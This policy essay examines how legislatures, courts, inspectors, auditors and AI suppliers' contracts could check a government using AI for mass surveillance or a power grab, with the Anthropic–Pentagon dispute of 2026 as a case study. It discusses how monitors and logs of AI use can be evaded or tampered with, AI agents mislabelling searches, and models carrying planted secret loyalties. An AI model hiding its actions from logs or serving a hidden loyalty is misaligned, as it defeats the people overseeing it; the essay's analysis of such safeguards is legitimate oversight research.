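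Rivals also have to worry about coups. In the Chinese army, political commissars share authority with commanders so that the Communist Party keeps control. This system protects the party rather than the public, and it may well make Chinese units slower. But it suggests that an army can divide command and still be a formidable opponent.

The hardest case for these limits is an attack at home. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. A country that had barred all its autonomous weapons from operating on its own territory would struggle to stop a similar attack. A better rule would let interceptors that can hit only aircraft operate at home under standing orders, but keep drones that can attack people or buildings locked until several officials agreed to release them. A plotter could still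 use the interceptors to ground the air force, or to shoot down the helicopters of units that tried to stop him, so the cap on how many weapons one officer commands should also cover interceptors.

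## Oversight of government AI by legislatures, courts and inspectors

A president can weaken his opponents without force by searching their records for grounds to prosecute or embarrass them. Suppose he targets 10,000 judges, journalists, election officials and opposition politicians. If an analyst needed a month to search one person's messages, travel and tax records, the work would keep more than 800 analysts busy for a year. Some of them would probably refuse or tell a reporter, whereas AI agents might finish the whole search in days.

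Longview Philanthropy points out that governments and businesses already collect data faster than they can analyse it. The shortage of analysts has accidentally protected people by limiting how much of that data governments can use. As AI removes that limit in intelligence, policing and ordinary administration, the institutions that oversee government have to provide more of the protection.

### What oversight needs

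Oversight requires four things: a rule that forbids some uses of AI, a record of what officials did, someone they do not control who has access to the record, and a way for that person to stop the use or alert somebody who can. If one fails, the others achieve little. A government that spends heavily on logging, for example, gets very little oversight if no outsider can read the logs. To illustrate with numbers, if each of the four independently works 80% of the time, oversight works about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If three never fail and the fourth works 10% of the time, oversight works only 10% of the time.

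Oversight is easiest when people know about the decisions that affect them. When a welfare office refuses someone a payment, it sends them a letter, and they can appeal. Even then, correction can be slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income estimates to demand money from welfare recipients for about four years before the government conceded in court in 2019 that the method had no legal basis. People under secret surveillance are not notified, so an institution has to check on their behalf, and the United States has several that could.

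| Institution | What it can demand | How fast it acts | How the executive can obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony, usually if the majority backs a subpoena | Days for a briefing, years for a disputed subpoena | Refuse, or brief only a few members |
| Foreign intelligence court | An application before surveillance starts, and reports of violations | Hours to months | Leave out facts, or never apply |
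| Ordinary court | Evidence, once somebody sues or faces charges | Hours in an emergency, otherwise years | Claim that the evidence is a state secret |
| Inspector general | Nearly all of a department's records | Months | Dismiss the inspector or block the inquiry |
| Government Accountability Office | Most agency records | Months to more than a year | Designate the activity as foreign intelligence |
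| Whistleblower in classified work | Nothing, but can report what they have seen | About three weeks to reach Congress, at best | Hold up the complaint or withdraw a security clearance |

### The Church Committee and the 1978 act

For 30 years after the Second World War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors secretly obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from American telegraph companies. The FBI ran a secret campaign to disrupt civil rights and anti-war groups, and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated these programmes in 1975 and 1976.

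Every part of the oversight system had been weak. No statute clearly governed wiretaps for national security. The agencies kept records, but no outsider had a firm right to see them, and many members of Congress preferred not to ask. Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps people inside the United States for foreign intelligence.

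The Church Committee is an encouraging precedent, but it had two advantages that a future committee may lack. Democrats controlled Congress while a Republican was president, so the majority had a political reason to investigate. Journalists had also published enough for the committee to know what to ask for. The reforms also came three decades after the telegram programme began, which would be far too late to stop an AI-assisted power grab.

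### Committees in Congress

Congressional committees can compel testimony, and Congress can cut off an agency's money. But the prosecutors who could charge an official for defying a subpoena work for the president, and a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can take years. A House committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

Agencies can also obstruct a committee they appear to be helping. In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. Its staff worked through more than six million pages on computers that the CIA supplied. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's side of the system. The committee's public summary appeared that December.

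Even a well-informed committee cannot order an agency to stop using an AI system. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to do that, and the president can veto it. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, and have signalled that they will examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. They can issue subpoenas and refuse funds, but overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

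### What the courts caught and missed

A court can order the government to stop a practice only if somebody brings a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Defendants in ordinary criminal cases have a better chance of challenging surveillance, since prosecutors have to show them the evidence. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search when they made Google hand over location data for phones near the scene of a 2019 robbery. The ruling came seven years after the crime.

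The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court avoids this problem by reviewing surveillance before it starts. Its judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government. For an individual wiretap, they must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners abroad without an order for each one, and the court instead approves the procedures for up to a year at a time (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those foreigners and can search them later.

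In 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under Section 702, ruled part of the programme unconstitutional, and forced the NSA to change it. However, the judges had been approving the programme since 2008 and learned about these messages only when the government told them.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved surveillance it should have refused. From 2006 it let the NSA collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden leaked the programme in 2013, and an appeals court ruled two years later that Congress had never authorised it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the surveillance court had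 granted.

A March 2026 ruling shows both the court's value and its dependence on honest records. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, analysts had used filters to narrow their results to one American's messages without the approval, written justification and record that the law has required for such searches since 2024. The court treated the filtering as a search and ordered changes to the filters, but it allowed collection to continue for another year. The government was supposed to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it had still not done so 44 days later, when two senators' complaint became public.

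In March the FBI claimed that 98.9% of its searches for Americans followed the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, points out that agencies did not log filtered searches as searches, so neither the audits nor the annual count included them. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 logged searches and find 11 violations, a compliance rate of 98.9%. If analysts had made another 500 improper searches without logging them, the true rate would be about 66%. An AI agent that labels its searches as something else could cause the same problem of log completeness on a much larger scale.

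### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. This is a good form of oversight because the executive needs a majority in both chambers to keep the power, and Congress can demand changes in return. Congress made 56 changes when it renewed the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*.

The deadline worked less well in 2026. The House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. But the court's March order lets collection continue until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. After the March order expires, the government will generally need a court order for each target. Two senior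 Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An executive order could not override FISA, but it might move some surveillance beyond the court's supervision.

Supporters of FISA Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress arrives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports an effort to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) says this was still unsettled on 18 November. The House passed a version in April that would extend Section 702 to 2029, with criminal penalties for knowing violations and a monthly review of every FBI search for an American, but the Senate refused to take it up.

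Advocacy groups want the government to get a warrant before it searches for an American's messages. Their letter, reported in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, lists earlier searches on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A proposed monthly review would come from the intelligence director's office, which answers to the president, whereas a warrant needs a judge's agreement in advance. Intelligence officials object that warrants would slow urgent investigations, so the rule would need an emergency exception. But the delay also protects people, because an AI agent that could search for 10,000 Americans overnight would first need 10,000 warrants.

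### Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. Inspectors are good at finding out whether a safeguard required by the rules exists in practice. When the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's searches in October 2025, he found that the office auditing the searches was understaffed and that the FBI was merging it into another division.

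Inspectors general are a much weaker check on agency heads and the president. The heads of the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the CIA can block some inquiries on national security grounds, though Congress has to be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

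The president cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, so the office is less exposed to pressure from him. It can sue most agencies for records, except those about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This makes it easier for the GAO to examine AI that decides welfare claims than AI that selects people for surveillance.

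Whistleblowers can reveal things that an auditor would not know to ask for. In classified work, an employee with an urgent concern can complain to the intelligence inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible. The director of national intelligence then has seven days to send it to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director held it back. Congress received it on 25 September, about three weeks late, and only because the inspector general had told the committees about it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Forethought wants whistleblowers in national security to be freer to speak to Congress, which would stop a director from blocking their complaints.

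### The rules for national security AI

Congress put its main rules for AI in the intelligence agencies in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Section 6602 requires the head of each agency to track how its AI performs, including its safety, accountability and lawfulness (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025). Section 6603 calls for testing standards proportionate to risk and applies the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to public models that they run on classified systems (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). Another clause states that these provisions do not authorise officials to make a supplier alter a model to favour a viewpoint, but it does not forbid them from doing so.

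The two sections omit most of the oversight chain. They do not define lawful use, require agencies to show the results to an inspector or a committee, or set a penalty. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls them threadbare compared with the Biden administration's rules, but welcomes them because they treat the governance of this AI as a matter for Congress as well as the president. The same act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and Congress could easily demand similar reports about surveillance.

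The Biden rules came from National Security Memorandum 25 and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Before using AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as classifying someone as a security threat, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system and, where feasible, have someone not involved in developing it evaluate it. Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses every year and give staff ways to report misuse.

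President Trump replaced all this on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It kept the general commitments to testing, civil liberties and accountable commanders, and forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech. It dropped the list of prohibited uses, the annual inventory and the procedures for reporting misuse. Some of these could return, because the memorandum ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, which was to resemble the Office of Management and Budget's rules for civilian agencies where appropriate.

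Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the memo (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He is right about the language on accountability. But an inspector can easily check whether an agency has made an inventory, while checking whether a commander has remained "responsible" is much harder.

Under the 2024 framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would unacceptably impede critical operations. Waivers lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to notify the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. Memorandum 11 has no equivalent. Its one-year waivers let agencies keep suppliers whose contracts they would otherwise have to end.

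The old framework would not have stopped a president either. Nearly everyone who received its reports worked for him, and, like Memorandum 11, it stated that nobody could enforce it in court. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should write the limits into law because it is unresolved who decides which surveillance is lawful. If the president's own lawyers decide, a rule against unlawful surveillance restrains him much less than it restrains his subordinates.

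### Europe's exclusion and the German court

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, because it does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers the police, who generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition in public to find someone. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A government could try to escape these rules by moving a system from the police to an intelligence agency, although the Act still applies to a system that serves both.

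National law and human rights courts have to fill the gap. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down rules on foreign surveillance in a case brought by journalists who could not prove that the intelligence service had intercepted their communications. Such plaintiffs have better access to the courts in Germany than in the United States, where the Supreme Court turned similar ones away. After the ruling, Germany created an Independent Control Council, whose panel of experienced judges must approve much of the service's foreign surveillance in advance. But a parliamentary committee elects these judges, so a party that dominated parliament for long enough could choose sympathetic ones.

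### AI logs as official records

Forethought and Longview Philanthropy favour treating the logs of government AI as official records. American agencies may not destroy federal records without the National Archives' approval, so they would have to keep these logs, and investigators would know that the logs should exist. This matters because, as Forethought notes, government contracts often forbid the supplier from keeping any data.

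Storing the logs would be cheap. If three million officials and soldiers each had 50 exchanges a day with AI, averaging 10 kilobytes, they would produce about 375 terabytes in a working year. Storing that for a year at $20 per terabyte a month would cost $90,000, though classified storage and the logs of busy AI agents would cost far more. Checking logs for secrets before releasing them would cost more than storing them. The logs would also be a tempting target for spies. To reduce misuse by the government itself, Longview suggests limiting the purposes for which anyone may read the logs and having judges control access.

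The proposal fails if officials use an unlogged system, which only an independent record would reveal, or if they break the law. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and nobody faced charges. A separate law gives presidents wide control over White House records while they are in office.

### Automatic referral to a court or committee

Forethought also proposes that software flag suspicious AI use directly to a body such as the foreign intelligence court or a congressional committee. This could be much faster than waiting for an inspector, and no official would have to risk their career by reporting it.

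False alarms would be the main drawback. Suppose a government has ten million AI sessions a day, ten of them abusive, and a detector catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.1% of innocent sessions. The detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 200 reviewers. The detector could instead cover only searches for data about judges, legislators, journalists and candidates. If there were 20,000 of those a day, it would raise about 20 false alarms, which one person could check in an afternoon. It would miss abuses in other sessions, but these are the searches a would-be dictator is most likely to need.

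Each referral would show secrets to more people, so the reviewers would need clearances and secure rooms. Federal courts do not give general advice, so Congress would have to give a court a specific decision to make, such as whether to suspend a search. A committee could receive a warning but could not suspend anything by itself. Referral fails if the recipients prefer to do nothing, or if the executive controls the detector, since officials could set it to ignore certain accounts.

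### Auditors and AI tools for the other branches

Forethought wants the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. A team of 50 specialists costing $250,000 each would need $12.5 million a year, about 0.02% of the $53.6 billion request for military drones. The team would also add little risk to secrecy, because about four million Americans already hold or are eligible for security clearances. However, the auditors would achieve little unless Congress also narrowed the exception for foreign intelligence records. They would still depend on the executive for their clearances, so a president could refuse or delay clearance for auditors he disliked.

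AI could help legislators and judges keep up. The Senate's interrogation inquiry involved six million pages, or about 3.6 billion tokens at 600 tokens a page. At $5 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $18,000. It would make mistakes, but staff could check the passages it found instead of spending years searching for them. Judges could use a similar tool to compare a surveillance application with earlier ones and look for missing facts.

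These tools would have to run on classified machines that the executive does not control. Otherwise, the agency under investigation could see every question. The model should come from a different developer than the one that supplies the agency. Legislators would also need prompt access to good models. Forethought notes that parts of the executive may now get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do.

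Better oversight tools do not help if the majority in Congress does not want to investigate a president of its own party. Germany partly solves this problem by letting a quarter of the members of its parliament force an inquiry. Congress could let a third of an intelligence committee order an audit of a classified AI system. The opposition would sometimes abuse this power to harass the administration, so the law might allow only two such audits a year.

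## What suppliers can refuse by contract

A president whose party controls Congress may escape investigation for years, but his officials still need someone to supply their AI. Private companies own most of the strongest models and can sell them on condition that the customer does not use them for certain purposes. Forethought sees an advantage in such terms of service because a government cannot change them without the supplier's agreement. By contrast, a president can rewrite his own administration's rules on AI, as Trump did in June 2026.

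That argument faced a hard test in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two of its conditions.

### Whose servers the model runs on

A contract can list forbidden uses, give the supplier a right to inspect how the customer uses the model, and let the supplier suspend the service after a breach. How useful these terms are depends mostly on who runs the model.

Suppose an interior ministry has promised not to use a model to monitor protesters, and the model runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier can filter the ministry's requests, read the logs if the contract allows it, and cut off the ministry's account within minutes. The ministry can't retrain the model to get around these controls because it doesn't have the weights. The controls would work even if the model would comply with every request.

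If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, the same promise is much weaker. The supplier can't see the requests or switch the model off. It can inspect only if the ministry lets its inspectors in, and a right to suspend is little more than a right to ask the ministry to stop. The supplier can still refuse to deliver its next model. That threat is stronger when models are improving quickly, but it won't deter a minister who needs only the model he already has.

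Governments have good reasons to want their own servers, because they keep classified networks off the internet and no army wants a company able to switch off its software during a battle. When Poland bought Palantir's Maven, a system for battlefield analysis, its defence minister said that Polish forces would keep all the servers and data, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. If so, the arrangement protects Poland from Palantir, but it would also make it harder for Palantir to notice misuse by Polish officials.

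A supplier could also sue over a breach, but American courts can generally only award it money, not order the government to comply with the contract. If an agency breached the contract by using the model to watch protesters, the supplier would struggle to show that it had lost money as a result. Standard federal terms for commercial products also require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, so it can suspend service only if the contract has a clause that plainly allows it.

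### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract that had worked smoothly for some time. Neither side contests most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms, and in July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

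In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

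Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

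Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies cut off Claude within days.

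Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. They were based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains, is broader and covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

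In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises its reasons.

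| | California, Section 3252 | Washington, Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement about terms | Yes, because training restrictions into Claude "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |
| Were milder measures available? | The Pentagon never showed that it had considered any | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a clean break |
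| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had notice beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

The two courts' answers on supply chain risk can both be right because the laws are worded differently. The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on that point, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin relied heavily on Michael's memo, which complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press. The Washington majority gave more weight to the years in which Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety without losing any government work.

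On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

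If the Washington ruling stands, it could weaken contracts as a check on any government. National Law Review notes that the same reasoning could cover a company that can cut off a customer for non-payment or send out software updates. A supplier has the strongest contractual check if it runs the model on its own servers and reserves the right to suspend service, but this would also give the government a reason to exclude it.

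### What the contract prevented

Forethought's claim held in a narrow sense. The Pentagon spent months asking for new terms, and Anthropic never agreed. The government would not have needed an ultimatum if it could have rewritten the contract by itself.

But the government had other ways to get what it wanted. Hegseth's January order changed the terms on which the Pentagon would buy from any AI company. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to supply Claude anyway. He never carried out the threat, and no court has ruled on it. The government punished Anthropic's refusal with the designation. The Pentagon could also buy from a rival, which even Lin agreed it was free to do, so a contract term can keep one company's product out of a project but can't stop the project itself.

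The refusal also did not remove Claude from the Pentagon immediately. Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the company had no way to shut down copies already running on Pentagon systems. It is hard for an outsider to know whether Anthropic's terms ever prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack.

Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about dealing with it. Anthropic could afford this, and the Washington judges noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller supplier threatened with the same losses might well have signed.

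The refusal may have helped most by attracting publicity. The Pentagon had to ask for the change, and Congress and the public learned from the dispute which limits the Pentagon wanted removed. Three senators introduced bills on military AI within months. A general planning a coup would not want to attract such attention by asking a supplier to drop a ban on autonomous weapons.

### The terms that OpenAI accepted

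OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It has since described limits that sound much like those Anthropic had insisted on. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published principles on 8 July stating that its defence contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions.

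| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Other decisions | Anthropic agreed to drop most other restrictions | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| Result | Designation and removal | Continuing work with the Pentagon |

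The Pentagon excluded one company over two bans but accepted similar ones from another, even though Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" into every contract. The definitions may explain the different treatment. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" restricts the Pentagon only if the term covers more than surveillance that is already illegal. For example, it might cover buying Americans' location records from data brokers and having AI combine them, which may be legal. Similarly, a ban on "directing" autonomous weapons might still allow a model to pick out their targets.

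In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the protections OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its customer. The full wording of the contracts would be much better evidence, as would a statement of who decides whether a use is lawful.

The best account of the Pentagon's other suppliers comes from Hegseth, who told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. If he was right, those companies either had no terms comparable to Anthropic's or did not intend to insist on them.

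### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon has a strong case. Voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of an AI company. An army also has to know its tools will work. Michael claims that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have been unworkable during a missile attack.

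Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of critical technology. The judges in Washington also worried about reliability. At the hearing in May, one of them called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to the models the Pentagon would buy instead, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model.

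Company vetoes are also risky, because an executive planning a power grab would be very dangerous if he could switch an army's weapons on and off.

Anthropic's case is also strong. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and no one should have to provide a tool for a use they consider dangerous. Limiting a model to "lawful" uses gives little protection when the president's own lawyers decide what is lawful. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

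Whether a supplier's refusal is acceptable depends largely on when it is made. If a company names the forbidden uses before it signs, the government knows what it is buying and can go elsewhere. If the company approves or rejects individual missions during a war, it has some control over the army, which is dangerous. Anthropic's two written bans were of the first kind, but a power to grant exceptions by telephone would have been much closer to the second. The government was entitled to take its business elsewhere. Its attempt to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic went much further, and its own lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

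It would be better for Congress to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing than to leave the decision to a company's chief executive or a defense secretary. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Until Congress acts, contracts are one of the few limits that a president cannot cancel by memorandum.

### Breaches the supplier cannot see

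A ban is hard to enforce if the supplier never learns that the customer has broken it. Many customers ask for *zero data retention*, under which the supplier deletes each request and answer as soon as the model has replied. They have good reason to, because stored requests can leak or attract spies.

A supplier that keeps no record of requests can still filter each one as it arrives, if the model runs on the supplier's servers. The filter might catch a request for help making a nerve agent. It is much less likely to catch mass surveillance, because a request to summarise one person's messages may be part of a legitimate investigation. The breach becomes visible only when someone sees 50,000 such requests about 50,000 people, which requires a record of past requests.

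According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Much of the contract also ran through other companies' platforms, which further separated Anthropic from the people using its model. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out from a journalist or a whistleblower.

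Even asking how the military used Claude was risky for Anthropic. One of its executives once asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still listed the question in his memo among the reasons to distrust Anthropic. A contractual right to inspect would make such questions routine.

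The government, rather than the supplier, could keep the full record, give the record's fingerprints to an outsider, and let a cleared inspector read the entries if something looked wrong. The existing risk scores could show when to look. Suppose an agency sends a million prompts a day and about 200 of them usually score high for surveillance. If the number rose to 5,000, the supplier could demand an inspection without reading any prompts. A small breach would not show up in these totals. An agency that controlled the monitor could also tamper with it, so someone outside the agency should check that it is working.

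A contract could also require a named official to certify every three months that the agency has kept to the terms. This takes little effort, and although a dishonest official could sign anyway, it adds one more person who could refuse to sign if the agency has broken the terms.

### One supplier or several

Buying AI from several companies limits how much of a government's AI one secret loyalty can affect. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having planted one. With a single supplier, the chance that every system the government uses is compromised is 5%. With four independent suppliers, the chance that at least one has planted a secret loyalty rises to about 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), but the chance that all four have is one in 160,000. The government also becomes less dependent on any one executive.

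But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get around a refusal. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of refusing to help with an illegal surveillance programme. A government with only one possible supplier fails 80% of the time. If it can ask four, and each decides independently, all of them refuse only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the government finds a willing supplier 59% of the time. Its real chance is probably higher, because the companies it asks later have seen what happened to the first one that refused.

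Having several suppliers also makes replacement quicker. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. A delay that long gives courts time to act and journalists time to ask questions, and an election may take place. If three other companies' models are already running on the same network, officials can move the work in an afternoon. They might also use an open-weight model, which they can run without a supplier who could object.

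Suppliers could agree to refuse the same uses so that the government could not escape one supplier's limits by switching to another, but an agreement between competitors not to sell might break antitrust law. Congress could instead require every government AI contract to include the most important limits, so that changing suppliers would not remove them.

For a few very dangerous systems, Congress could go further and require models from two independent companies to approve an action, with each company free to withdraw its model. If each company independently had an 80% chance of refusing an illegal use, the government would obtain both models only 4% of the time. But either company could also stop the system, by withdrawing its model or by accident. That might be tolerable for software that searches Americans' private records, but not for missile defence.

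## Whether the safeguards would fail together

Requiring models from two companies makes illegal use much harder only if the companies decide independently. A president who threatened both with the treatment Anthropic received might get both to comply. Approvals, logs, inspectors and courts could also fail together, because several of them may depend on the same executive, computer system or political party.

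### The common-cause calculation

Suppose two checks each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. Now suppose a fifth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, such as an administrator who can switch off both. That cause disables both checks 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of the time. Each check also fails from independent causes 8% of the time, and those failures coincide 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of the time. In total, both checks fail about 2.6% of the time.

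Engineers call this the *beta factor* model. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, apply a version of it to control software in nuclear plants. If each of n checks fails with probability Q, and a fraction β of its failures come from a cause that disables them all, the chance that every check fails is roughly

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

With Q at 10%, the formula gives these results:

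| | No shared cause | A fifth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks | 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Three checks | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Ten checks | One in ten billion | 2.0% | 5.0% |

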